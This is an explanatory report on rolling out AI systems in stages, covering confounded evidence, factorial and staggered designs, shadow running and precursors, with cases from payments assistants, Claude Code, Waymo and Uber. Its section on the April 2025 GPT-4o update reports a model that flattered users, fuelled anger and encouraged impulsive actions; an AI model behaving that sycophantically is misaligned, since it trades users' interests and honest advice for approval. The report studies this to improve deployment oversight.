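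Software can measure similarity by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. Zhao warns against inferring failure rates this way, because two requests with the same meaning can still get a correct answer and a wrong one. Polish and Irish requests could therefore have similar embeddings but different failure rates. A similarity measure is trustworthy if it predicts failures in groups that were not used to build it, and a chatbot developer may be better able to test this than an insurer. Jang had four cities, but a company that operates in thirty languages could hold out each language in turn and check whether the measure predicted its failure rate.

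The assumption of a fixed system is harder to meet. Zhao cites a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. If the payments company changes its model in the week it opens in Poland, the Irish evidence concerns a different system as well as different customers. The assumption is also harder to meet when a system has memory. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that accounts for the mix of tasks, but it assumes that every task starts in a fresh session and excludes agents and assistants that carry information from one task to the next.

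For agents, *SCAFFOLD* (Cho and Gupta, 2026) proposes deciding separately for each claim whether the old evidence still counts, which may be a better goal than a single number for how much it counts. Each piece of evidence supports its claim only under certain conditions, such as an unchanged refund policy. After a change, someone checks these conditions one by one. The evidence stands only if they all still hold, and if nobody knows whether one does, the evidence doesn't count until somebody finds out.

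Their example is close to the payments assistant. An agent has passed tests on refunds of up to $100 in a region where it doesn't need a supervisor's approval. It must now refund $150 in another region, where approval is required. The test that it sends correctly formatted requests to the payment system still counts if that system hasn't changed, but the tests of the amount and the approval rule no longer count. Whether earlier refunds reached customers' accounts is weak evidence of how refunds will settle in another jurisdiction, so settlement remains an open question.

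Under this approach, the direction of a change also matters, because more of the old evidence still applies when an agent's permissions narrow than when they widen. An agent that only read records in testing may have shown that it understands them, but this is no evidence that it can safely delete them.

Checking claim by claim can save work. In another of their invented examples, an agent that reconciles invoices has passed 12 checks, and then a tax library starts rounding differently. Only the three tax checks depend on the old rounding, so the other nine results stand. Nothing is saved if tracing the dependencies takes more work than repeating the nine checks. The main danger is a dependency that nobody listed. For example, a backup test might confirm that the file exists and is intact without restoring it. If a database upgrade then means old backups can't be restored, every listed condition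 still holds and the test result still appears valid. Cho and Gupta have run no experiments, and they accept that a good existing system for tracking versions and policies might do just as well.

Even less evidence may carry over when several agents interact. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) recommends rerunning the whole test procedure in each new deployment and does not treat the earlier failure rates as transferable.

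Old records also need to be detailed enough for the new question. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that show that a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The payments company would have the same problem if its Irish logs recorded only "wrong decision". Refusing a valid refund and paying a false one are different failures, and a move to Poland could make one more common without changing the other.

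For common failures, the company can avoid most of these problems by testing again in Poland, because conversations are much easier to collect than miles. But showing that a failure occurs in at most one in a million conversations would take about three million conversations without a failure. The company would then have to rely on its old record, and its answer could depend mostly on whether it was 99% or 80% sure that Poland was no worse.

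## Why widening several axes at once confounds the evidence

Methods for reusing old evidence assume that the system stays fixed while its setting changes in one known way. Many launches break this assumption. For example, a company may admit new users and switch on a new function on the same day to avoid the cost of a second announcement.

Suppose the payments assistant has so far served individual customers and can only advise them about refunds. The company records 10 incidents per 100,000 sessions. It then opens the assistant to small shops, and for them alone it lets the assistant issue refunds. The shops have 25 incidents per 100,000 sessions. If nothing else changed, the increase has three parts:

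**15 = population effect + permission effect + interaction**

The population effect is the change the company would have seen if the shops had joined without the new permission. The permission effect is the change it would have seen if individual customers had received the permission. The interaction is any effect of the two changes together beyond the sum of their separate effects. One equation can't determine three unknowns, so very different explanations fit the same result. The last two columns give incidents per 100,000 sessions for two combinations the company never tried.

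| Explanation | Population | Permission | Interaction | Shops without the permission | Individual customers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops are riskier | +15 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| The permission is risky | 0 | +15 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Each raises the risk | +10 | +2.5 | +2.5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Only the combination is risky | 0 | 0 | +15 | 10 | 10 |
| Shops are much riskier, but the permission helps | +20 | −5 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
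| Shops are safer, but the permission is very risky | −5 | +20 | 0 | 5 | 30 |

Each of these is plausible. The risk could come only from the combination if fraudsters registered as shops only because the assistant could now pay them. The permission could help if the assistant used to give people wrong instructions for claiming a refund and now issues the refund itself.

In the row where each change raises the risk, shops have twice the incident rate and the permission adds a quarter, so the result is 10 × 2 × 1.25 = 25. Interactions like this are common because the terms of the harm formula multiply. A permission that makes each failure a little worse does more damage among users who cause more failures.

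Statisticians call this problem *confounding*. According to NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of an engineering statistics handbook, it means that the experimenter has "lost the ability to estimate some effects and/or interactions". Engineers sometimes accept confounding to save on test runs, and then assume that the interactions are small. There is some support for this assumption in software. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* argues that interference between simultaneous A/B tests is less common than people think. (An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results.)

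Even if the payments company ruled out an interaction, it would still know only that the population and permission effects add up to 15. Permissions and features may also interact more often than the page designs that many A/B tests compare. For example, account look-up, browsing and outgoing email are far more dangerous together than apart.

Collecting more data would give the company a more precise estimate of the total rate, but still wouldn't show what caused it. If the 25 incidents came from 100,000 sessions, the 95% interval for the shops' rate would run from about 16 to 37 incidents per 100,000 sessions. With ten million sessions at the same rate, it would narrow to between 24 and 26.

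If staff read the incidents and find that 15 of the 25 were refunds to the wrong person, they can conclude that the assistant couldn't have caused those 15 without the refund permission. But the permission might cause fewer incidents among individual customers, who may ask for refunds less often. And if only the combination of the permission and the shops is risky, separate teams investigating each factor could both attribute all 15 extra incidents to the one they studied. Each team would be right that removing its factor would have prevented the incidents.

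The number of possible effects grows quickly with the number of changes. Two changes have three possible effects, one from each change and one from their interaction. Three changes have seven, and six have 63. Between March and November, the payments company widened all six axes, so a simple comparison of the two months would give it one equation for 63 unknowns. Most of the 63 effects are probably close to zero, but the company couldn't tell which.

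### When a safer population hides a dangerous permission

Confounding can also make a dangerous change look harmless. Suppose the company had given the refund permission to large firms with trained bookkeepers instead of small shops. Among individual customers, the permission would add 20 incidents per 100,000 sessions and bring the rate to 30. The bookkeepers make half as many mistakes, which takes off 15. The company therefore sees:

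**10 + 20 − 15 = 15**

A rise from 10 to 15 incidents per 100,000 sessions looks modest and would pass a gate that allowed up to 20, so the company extends the permission to its individual customers. Their rate rises from 10 to 30. If these customers have a million sessions a week, their incidents rise from 100 a week to 300.

The bookkeepers prevent 15 incidents, partly because of an interaction between the two changes. Without the permission, there would have been 10 incidents, and the bookkeepers would have prevented 5 of them. The other 10 prevented incidents are half of the 20 that the permission adds. The company can't separate these effects using only its total incident count.

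A stage with no incidents has the same weakness. Suppose the bookkeepers complete 100,000 sessions without an incident. By the rule of three, their incident rate with the refund permission is probably below 3 per 100,000 sessions. But if they requested refunds in only one session in 50, the assistant issued 2,000 refunds, and up to 3 in 2,000 could still go wrong. Individual customers might request refunds in one session in five. Even if each refund were no riskier for them, the clean record would be consistent with up to 30 incidents per 100,000 of their sessions, ten times the bookkeepers' limit.

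A launch without incidents can clear several changes at once if none of them could have reduced incidents. Pooled blood testing works the same way. If a mixture of samples from ten people tests negative, a laboratory can usually conclude that none of the ten is infected, because one person's blood doesn't cancel another's infection. A developer might be able to argue that two new permissions couldn't reduce incidents, but this is much harder to argue for a new population, which could easily be more careful, better informed or less interested in the risky function.

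### Pooled results from a gradual rollout

To avoid comparing one month with another, a developer can give a feature to a random share of users and compare them with everyone else over the same period. Developers often use a *ramp-up*, starting with a small share and raising it as their confidence grows. The two groups are alike at any one moment but may differ over the whole rollout, because the share with the feature rises while the mix of users changes.

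The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) demonstrates this with a simulation of 2,000,000 visitors to a fantasy football site. The site tests whether a new display of player statistics leads more people to buy premium accounts. On the first visit, each visitor gets either the current display or the new one at random and keeps it for the rest of the week. Frequent users tend to arrive early in the week, so they make up about three-quarters of new arrivals in the first half and a quarter in the second.

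If 10% of visitors get the new display all week, 3.90% of people with the current display buy an account, compared with 3.71% of people with the new one. The current display is better. In a second run on the same simulated visitors, the site raises the new display's share from 10% to 50% halfway through:

| | Arrived in first half | Arrived in second half | Pooled | Each half weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
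| Current display | 2.95% | 4.83% | 3.62% | 3.89% |
| New display | 3.40% | 4.06% | 3.95% | 3.73% |

The new display now looks better in the pooled figures, so the site would adopt the worse option. People who arrived in the second half were more likely to buy with either display, and about 83% of the new display's users came from that half, compared with about 36% of the current display's users. The new display therefore looks better because its users were more likely to buy anyway. The simulation is so large that repeating it gives almost the same answer every time, so chance does not explain the result.

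The correction is to calculate each display's rate separately for every period in which the split stayed constant, then average the periods according to their share of all visitors. Half of the visitors arrived in each period here, so each gets a weight of 0.5:

**current display: 0.5 × 2.95% + 0.5 × 4.83% = 3.89%**

**new display: 0.5 × 3.40% + 0.5 × 4.06% = 3.73%**

These match the run without a ramp-up almost exactly. The site only has to record when each person joined the experiment. It doesn't have to identify the frequent users, or even establish that frequency matters.

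The same mistake can distort a safety comparison. If the purchases were incidents, the pooled figures would make the new version look more dangerous when it was actually safer.

### How this differs from Simpson's paradox

Ramp-ups can also produce *Simpson's paradox*, in which one option does better in every group but worse in the total. Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009), in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, warn that this makes it easy to pick the wrong winner. Microsoft (2009) gives a simplified example with a million users a day, of whom 1% get a new version on Friday and 50% on Saturday:

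| | Friday | Saturday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.02% of 990,000 | 1.00% of 500,000 | 1.68% |
| New version | 2.30% of 10,000 | 1.20% of 500,000 | 1.22% |

The percentages are the share of users who do what the company wants, such as buying something. The new version has a higher rate on each day but a lower rate overall, because 98% of its users came on Saturday, when the rates for both versions were lower. Weighting the days equally gives the new version the higher rate, at 1.75% against 1.51%.

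In the football simulation, the new display does better with early arrivals and the current one does better with late arrivals. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog therefore says that its example isn't Simpson's paradox, although the error has the same cause and correction.

In the Simpson's paradox case, the new version is better on each day, so comparing the versions day by day settles which one to use. In the football case, the choice depends on who will use the site. Working backwards from the published rates gives purchase rates of about 2.0% with the current display and 3.1% with the new one for frequent users, and about 5.8% and 4.4% for infrequent users. The new display would be the right choice if more than about 57% of users were frequent. A developer about to widen its population again would need those separate rates, because even a correctly weighted average describes only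 the mix of users who turned up.

Software that adjusts the shares automatically can make the problem worse. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing experiment in which an algorithm sent more traffic to whichever of two messages seemed to be doing better. After eight days it sent most of the traffic to message A, which had the better running average, even though message B had done better on most individual days. B then got so little traffic that a statistical test on day 14 couldn't distinguish the two. On the simulated football site, a similar algorithm usually chose the worse display, and in 267 of 300 simulations it produced fewer purchases than an ordinary A/B test. A developer that automatically widened access to a feature whenever its incident rate looked low would run the same risk.

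Weighting works only if both versions were in use in every period. The payments company gave the permission to every shop and no individual customer, so the share with the permission went from 0% to 100% at the same point that the population changed. There were no shops without the permission to serve as a comparison, so no choice of weights could separate the two effects.

### Claude Code's longest turns

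Anthropic met this difficulty when it tried to measure how much autonomy people gave Claude Code. The longest turns (99.9th percentile) had nearly doubled in length by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter from the middle of the month. Anyone tracking autonomy might have concluded from the drop that people had become more cautious.

Anthropic offers two other explanations. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users may have used the product differently. People returning from the holidays may also have moved from open-ended hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Anthropic suspects that a combination of these and other factors affected turn length, but says it "can't measure these changes in isolation". A new model, Opus 4.6, was also released in February. It can't have started the decline, but it could have contributed later, since a more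 capable model may finish the same work sooner.

Growth in users alone could have produced the fall. Suppose the existing users had a million turns a week, of which 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes, so that the 99.9th percentile was 45 minutes. If the number of users then doubled, and the newcomers added another million turns a week but none that long, only one turn in 2,000 would exceed 45 minutes and the 99.9th percentile would drop. But there would be as many long unattended runs as before, with the same chances for something to go wrong.

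Growth in the number of users can also hide an increase in the freedom that experienced users give Claude. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, which Anthropic says it would expect from a fast-growing product, because new users give Claude less freedom. Automatic approval rates could stay flat in the same way. If half of all sessions came from new users, who approved everything automatically 20% of the time, and half from experienced users, who did so 40% of the time, the overall rate would be 30%. If the number of sessions then doubled, all the extra ones came from new users, and experienced users went from 40% to 60%, the overall rate would still be 30%.

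Anthropic could investigate further by following people who joined in the same month. That would remove the effect of newcomers but not of the holidays, which everyone had at the same time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how a developer can test several changes separately and still miss their combined effect, although the update changed the system rather than the deployment envelope. *Sycophancy* is a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

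OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small adjustments independently, then combines them into one model and tests that. The update it describes included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

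The combined model also generally scored well on prepared test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and decided to rely on the positive results. The A/B test was a poor guide because people often enjoy being agreed with, so a model could score higher because it was more sycophantic.

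The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the changes interacted. Suppose each of three changes raised the share of sycophantic replies by 2 percentage points, and the tests could detect only a rise of 5 points or more. Each change would pass alone, but the update would add 6 points without any interaction. More sensitive tests of each change would have caught the problem if the effects simply added up. But if each change was harmless alone, only a test of the combination that measured sycophancy could have caught it.

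OpenAI also couldn't say how much each change had contributed. It wrote only that each "may have played a part", and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Rolling back the whole update was sensible, since waiting to find the cause would have prolonged the harm. But users lost any unrelated improvements in the update.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude Code

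Changes that a company makes weeks apart can still confound each other if their effects overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept deleting it | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
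| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. On 1 April, a user who thought Claude had got worse could have been noticing the reduced reasoning, the bug or both. Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug in the versions they were using.

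The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of testing, but it hurt performance in combination with other changes to the system prompt. Anthropic released it on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Engineers identified the instruction as a cause by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7. They could do this because lines are easy to remove from a prompt. Public access can't be withdrawn briefly and then restored in the same way, so its effect is harder to isolate.

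Anthropic faced a similar puzzle in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three separate bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse, and that running the service on three kinds of hardware made the puzzle harder.

### What the gate can still decide

A combined result is enough if the payments company only wants to know whether shops with the refund permission have an acceptable incident rate. That rate is 25 per 100,000, whatever caused it, and the company could reasonably use it to decide whether to admit more shops of the same kind on the same terms. If a product will always come as a single package, separating the effects may not be worth the effort.

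If 25 incidents per 100,000 sessions is too high, the company doesn't know whether to improve the checks on refunds or the way the assistant handles shopkeepers' questions. It also doesn't know what to withdraw. Taking away the permission would leave the shops with anything from 5 to 30 incidents per 100,000 sessions, depending on which of the explanations above is right, and under one of them the rate would rise. Withdrawing the whole launch is safer if the harm is serious, but the shops would lose the assistant even if they didn't cause the problem.

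Suppose the company removes only the permission and the shops' rate falls to 20. If nothing else changed in the meantime, the company now knows that the population effect was about 10. The remaining 5 come from the permission and the interaction together, and the company still doesn't know how much each contributes. If the permission accounts for all 5, individual customers with the permission would have 15 incidents per 100,000 sessions. If the interaction accounts for all 5, they would have 10. If the permission's own effect is 20 and the interaction is −15, they would have 30.

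There is therefore little evidence for deciding whether to approve the next widening, even if everyone is happy with the last one. The company can't claim that a permission is "no worse" for a new group when it has never measured the permission's effect by itself in any group. Combining the new group's results with the old ones could confound the evidence further, since the total would then depend on how many sessions each group contributed.

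Narrowing an envelope can create the same problem. A company that imposes two limits at once to stop an urgent harm, as X did with Grok's images, may later want to lift one but have no evidence about which limit was preventing the harm.

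## Rollout designs that keep the effects separate, and what they cost

To separate the effect of the shops from the effect of the refund permission, the payments company needed to plan who would get the permission and when.

### One axis at a time

The simplest plan admits the shops first and gives them the permission later.

| Weeks | Individual customers | Small shops |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Advice only | Not admitted |
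| 5–8 | Advice only | Advice only |
| 9–12 | Advice only | Refunds |

Suppose individual customers have 10 incidents per 100,000 sessions, while shops have 20 with advice only and 25 with refunds. In weeks 5–8 the company would measure a population effect of 10, the difference between shops and individual customers. In weeks 9–12 it would see the shops' rate rise by 5. Individual customers keep the same envelope throughout, so a rise in their rate would indicate that something else had changed, such as the start of Christmas shopping.

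This plan can't show what the permission would do among individual customers, because the 5 includes any interaction between the permission and the shops. It is also slow, since widening six axes in four-week stages would take 24 weeks.

### Factorial designs and Fisher's objection

A *factorial design* tests every combination. The company gives the permission to a random half of each group at the same time, and under the same assumptions it would find these incident rates per 100,000 sessions:

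| Weeks 1–4 | Advice only | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Individual customers | 10 | 12.5 |
| Small shops | 20 | 25 |

The permission adds 2.5 incidents among individual customers and 5 among shops, so the interaction is 2.5. All three effects are now separate. But the company can't randomly assign customers to be individuals or shops, so the population effect includes everything that differs between the two groups, and the design doesn't show which difference matters.

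The case for such designs comes from agriculture. Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the English research station Rothamsted, set out principles for making field trials more precise in *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926). He thought it "wholly mistaken" to investigate only one question at a time. *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) quotes that passage and illustrates it with an imaginary dispute. One researcher spends three years testing fertilisers on a single variety of a crop, while another compares varieties using a single fertiliser treatment and concludes that a different variety is better. Nobody knows whether the fertiliser results apply to that variety, or whether it would still be better with the fertiliser the first researcher recommends.

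A factorial trial also needs fewer sessions, because each one counts towards both comparisons. With 100,000 sessions in each of its four cells, the payments company can compare 200,000 sessions with the permission against 200,000 without it, and use the same 400,000 to compare shops with individuals. Testing each change separately against a shared baseline, with 200,000 sessions per group, would take 600,000. The saving depends on the interaction being small, because otherwise the average effect may describe neither group well.

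Yates's example of an interaction comes from a trial on peas. The total yields were 317.3 with neither fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Potash reduced the yield by 9.8 without nitrogen and by 38.0 with it, so someone who had tested potash alone would have thought it almost harmless. Each combination had only six plots, so chance could have produced the difference.

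It is unclear how often software changes interact this much. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026), a paper from LinkedIn, cites recent work suggesting that most interactions between online experiments are small. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) cites a case study of an e-commerce company where a large proportion of concurrent experiments interacted significantly, and ignoring the interactions often made a change look better than it was.

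Hosseini considers planned factorial designs impractical when separate teams launch features on their own schedules. The alternative is to separate the effects afterwards. An analyst groups users by which experiments they encountered, compares versions within each group, and weights the results by group size. This works only if each experiment assigned its users at random.

### Why test pilots take small steps

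A bad combination in a field trial ruins a plot of peas, but in a flight test it can kill the crew. Test pilots therefore usually follow a *build-up approach*, working from conditions they expect to be safer towards riskier ones. *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach* (Jespersen, 2021) gives a typical plan, going from low to high acceleration, small to large control inputs, and low to high airspeed.

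A factorial design includes the riskiest combination from the start. If an unexpected interaction caused one incident per 100 sessions in shops with refunds, a cell of 100,000 sessions would produce 1,000 incidents. A stage that began with 1,000 sessions would produce about ten, which should be enough to justify stopping. Limiting harm in this way is the main reason to accept a less efficient staged design when failures are serious.

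The company can still get most of the benefit of a factorial design by filling the cells in order of expected risk. It could first admit shops with advice only, then give refunds to a few individual customers, and then give refunds to a few shops, keeping the earlier groups running for comparison. Small cells give less precise estimates, and the sequence takes longer.

Flight testers also use factorial methods. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Edwards Tries New Test Method on C-17* describes a test of a military transport plane in which three pilots flew three manoeuvres at two flap settings, with either the existing flight controls or an alternative. A complete grid of these factors would have 36 combinations. Build-up is most useful for finding which conditions are safe enough to test, and a factorial design can then compare those conditions.

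### Staggered rollouts

A company can also introduce one change in different places at different times, in a random order. In this example, four countries already have the assistant and the change is the refund permission:

| Country | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Advice only | Refunds | Refunds | Refunds |
| Poland | Advice only | Advice only | Refunds | Refunds |
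| Spain | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | Refunds |
| Portugal | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

The countries that haven't switched show what would probably have happened without the permission, so the company can separate the permission's effect from a seasonal change that affects all four countries. It can also see whether incidents rise or fall as customers get used to the permission. If customers in each country got browsing in the same month as refunds, the company couldn't tell the two effects apart, so each change needs to reach the countries in a different order.

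*Model-assisted inference for dynamic causal effects in staggered rollout cluster randomized experiments* (2025) distinguishes designs that keep a never-treated group, such as Portugal, from *stepped-wedge* designs, in which everyone eventually gets the change. A stepped-wedge design is easier to justify to customers, but it leaves no untreated group for comparison after the final switch.

The main statistical weakness is the small number of countries. Four countries can fill these rows in only 24 orders, so even if the permission had no effect, the chance of drawing the order that made it look most dangerous would be 1 in 24, or about 4%. With three countries the chance would be 17%, however many sessions each had. Staggering by customer avoids this problem if there are hundreds of shops, but shops may share tips, and fraudsters can move to whichever shops have the permission.

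*Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, 2019) works out how fast to expand a change that is hard to remove. If the change's effect lasts for one period, the share of units with the change should rise in a straight line. If the effect lasts longer, the share should start smaller and end larger. Xiong chose these schedules to estimate the effect precisely, but starting small also limits early harm.

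*Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) notes that some analyses discard the first period or two after each switch, to allow for spillovers. A safety team could do this when estimating the long-run effect, but it should still count incidents from those periods when deciding whether to widen the deployment further, since the first weeks may be the most dangerous.

### A group held back

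With a *holdback*, a small random group stays at the old envelope while everyone else moves on:

| Existing customers | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Memory | Memory and refunds | Memory, refunds and browsing |
| 5%, chosen at random | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

By week 26, the difference between the groups gives the combined effect of all three features, including slow effects such as customers checking the assistant's work less carefully. To measure how much each feature contributed, the company would need a separate holdback for each one.

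A small holdback also gives a less precise answer. When incident rates are similar, a 5% holdback needs about five times as many total sessions as an even split to reach the same precision. The design works for permissions and features but not for a new population, because a company can't observe how shops would have used an assistant it never let them use.

### Shadow running

The assistant can also make decisions that nobody carries out. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines *shadow mode* as running an agent on real inputs while blocking writes to outside systems and irreversible actions.

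| Weeks 1–4 | Who decides the refund | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Individual customers | Staff | Records the refund it would have issued |
| Small shops | Staff | Records the refund it would have issued |

The company can compare the assistant and its staff on the same cases and check whether the assistant makes more mistakes with shops. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) adds that shadow running reveals missing data, fragile connections to other software, and corrections that employees had been making without telling anyone.

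A trial in which staff still make the decisions can't show how people would respond if the assistant made them. Fraudsters attracted by automatic refunds, for example, won't appear during the trial. The record also becomes less reliable after the assistant and staff first disagree. If the assistant would have paid a customer whom staff refused, the rest of the conversation shows what happened after a refusal.

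*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a live trial on part of the traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents. It favours shadow running or human approval for an agent that can alter records, since a rollback may not undo the damage.

Shadow running prevents direct harm, but people have to review the results. If the assistant and staff disagreed on 5% of 20,000 refunds, someone would have to examine 1,000 cases. They should also check a sample of the agreements, since the assistant and staff could both be wrong. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which proposes shadow running for software that blocks agents' actions, warns that sending people too many low-risk cases can lead them to approve mechanically or bypass the check.

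### Rare harms and their precursors

Dividing traffic between more groups leaves fewer serious failures in each. Suppose the company has a million sessions a week and one serious failure per million sessions:

| Cells | Sessions in each cell | Expected serious failures in each | Chance that a cell has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 4 | 250,000 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 64 (all combinations of six changes) | 15,625 | 0.016 | 98% |

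In the largest design, about 63 of the 64 cells would have no recorded events after a week. Even with two cells, the company would need about 45 million sessions, or 45 weeks of traffic, for an 80% chance of detecting that a permission had doubled the event rate from one to two per million sessions. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take roughly four times as many sessions.

Developers therefore have to rely on *precursors*, more common events that often come before the harm. For example, software might block a wrong refund in one of every 1,000 sessions, and the permission might double that rate. About 45,000 sessions would then give the same chance of detecting the change, and the company handles that many in about eight hours.

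A precursor is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm. An improved filter could double the number of blocked refunds while reducing the number that get through, and a permission may produce new kinds of mistake that the filter doesn't recognise. The company should therefore also measure the filter's catch rate in each cell, as it would for human reviewers.

### How Waymo approves a widening

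Waymo uses precursors because serious crashes are rare. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company combines actual collisions with near-collisions and simulated ones to predict a new release's collision rate. In some of these simulations, engineers estimate what the car would have done if a safety operator hadn't taken over (Waymo, 2020).

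This prediction is one of twelve criteria that Waymo considers before it approves a release:

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | Hazard analysis, cybersecurity, and verification that the system meets its requirements |
| Predicted driving | Avoiding collisions that others start, collision rate, blocking traffic, obeying road rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations likely to cause severe injury |
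| Problems found | Worst plausible severity of each bug, management of unresolved risks, and monitoring of cars in service |

Whoever approves a deployment also sets its size and speed. Waymo's safety board can exclude a condition such as denser fog, release the software to part of the fleet first, cap total mileage, and decide how to divide the miles between cities. The mileage cap directly limits N in the harm formula.

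Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company applies this analysis separately before major software updates, expansion into new areas, and the introduction of new vehicles. Favarò and colleagues add that moving onto freeways calls for a review of operations and incident management, and that a new set of sensors may need a further review. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a report for a new operating domain that covers how the domain differs from earlier ones and which test scenarios carry over. Regulators may add their own reviews. In January 2026, Waymo asked California's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for a wider domain that the DMV had already approved.

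These reviews make it harder for a new car to enter service based on an old car's record. But if new software and a new city start in the same week, the reviews alone don't keep their effects separate in later data.

Outsiders also can't easily judge how demanding the criteria are, because Waymo published no pass marks and combines the results qualitatively. The software release behind the school-bus violations came about three months after the paper, even though obeying road rules was already a criterion. A review before release therefore can't take the place of a gradual, closely monitored rollout.

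### How Uber traces a fault to one feature

Uber launches many app features at once, so it needs to know which one caused a new fault. In an undated account of its Auto Rollouts system, Uber describes giving each feature its own treatment and control groups. The system compares the two groups on crashes, frozen screens and ordinary events such as trip requests. If a feature makes one of these measures worse, the system can withdraw it automatically and identify the team responsible.

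Checking an ordinary statistical test repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Uber instead uses a *sequential test*, which allows continuous checking. Uber reports that its system has managed thousands of rollouts and doubled their speed, so keeping the effects separate doesn't always slow a company down.

The method works best for common events. Uber needs roughly 18,000 users to rule out, with 90% confidence, a 3% change in a measure that averages about 0.8. If that measure is the share of users who do something, and the 3% is relative, the same test would need about 70 million users for an event that affects one user in 1,000.

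### The order of steps

Starting with steps that are easy to reverse and observe is usually sensible, because a mistake does less harm and the company can improve its logs before it takes a step it can't undo. The payments company might begin with shadow running, then let the assistant issue small refunds that it can recall, and only later let it send money to outside accounts or give partners control.

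Jespersen shows why going from low to high can be the wrong order. The T-6B, a training aircraft, rolls slowly at low and medium speeds. If a pilot attempts a full roll with a small movement of the stick, the nose drops while the plane is upside down, and the plane ends up in a steep dive. A larger movement is safer. Granting only part of a permission can cause similar trouble. An assistant that can cancel a payment but can't issue its replacement may leave a customer without money for rent.

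An easy stage can also teach people the wrong habits. Pilots of the T-38C, a jet trainer, may get used to large control movements at low speed, then overstress the aircraft by making the same movements at high speed. Reviewers who approve hundreds of harmless €5 refunds may likewise be less alert when the assistant proposes one for €5,000. Starting with fewer but more varied cases might prepare them better.

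A step whose results can be observed may still reveal little about the next one. A year of reversible refunds would not show whether the assistant can recognise a fraudulent bank transfer, and waiting for more refunds would only delay that test. Jespersen advises test teams to reconsider the order as they learn, which is more useful than a fixed ranking of axes.

### Four practical objections

If a stage takes four weeks and the model changes every three, no stage will finish with the model it started with. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) warns that changing a live experiment can easily lead to wrong conclusions. The company could keep the old model until the stage ends, but this delays improvements. It could also assign the old and new models at random and treat the model as another factor, but it would then have to run both and divide the data further.

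Some changes require a return to an earlier stage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) proposes that if unsupported actions increase or monitoring changes, an agent should go back to shadow mode until new tests support its authority again. If the coding agent began to hand back more unchecked work after a model upgrade, that could also trigger the automatic demotion that Khan and Kumar K S propose. Repeating a fixed set of tests may be enough for a minor update.

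**Users combine features themselves.** A customer can copy text from a browsing assistant into one that sends email, even if the company never tested the two together. One feature can also lead people to another. In a LinkedIn case that Hosseini describes, one notification experiment raised the share of users who encountered a second experiment from 4% to 21%. Comparing people who chose to combine features with those who didn't would be misleading, because the first group is probably keener and differs in other ways. The company should compare everyone offered a feature with everyone not offered it, and test dangerous combinations deliberately.

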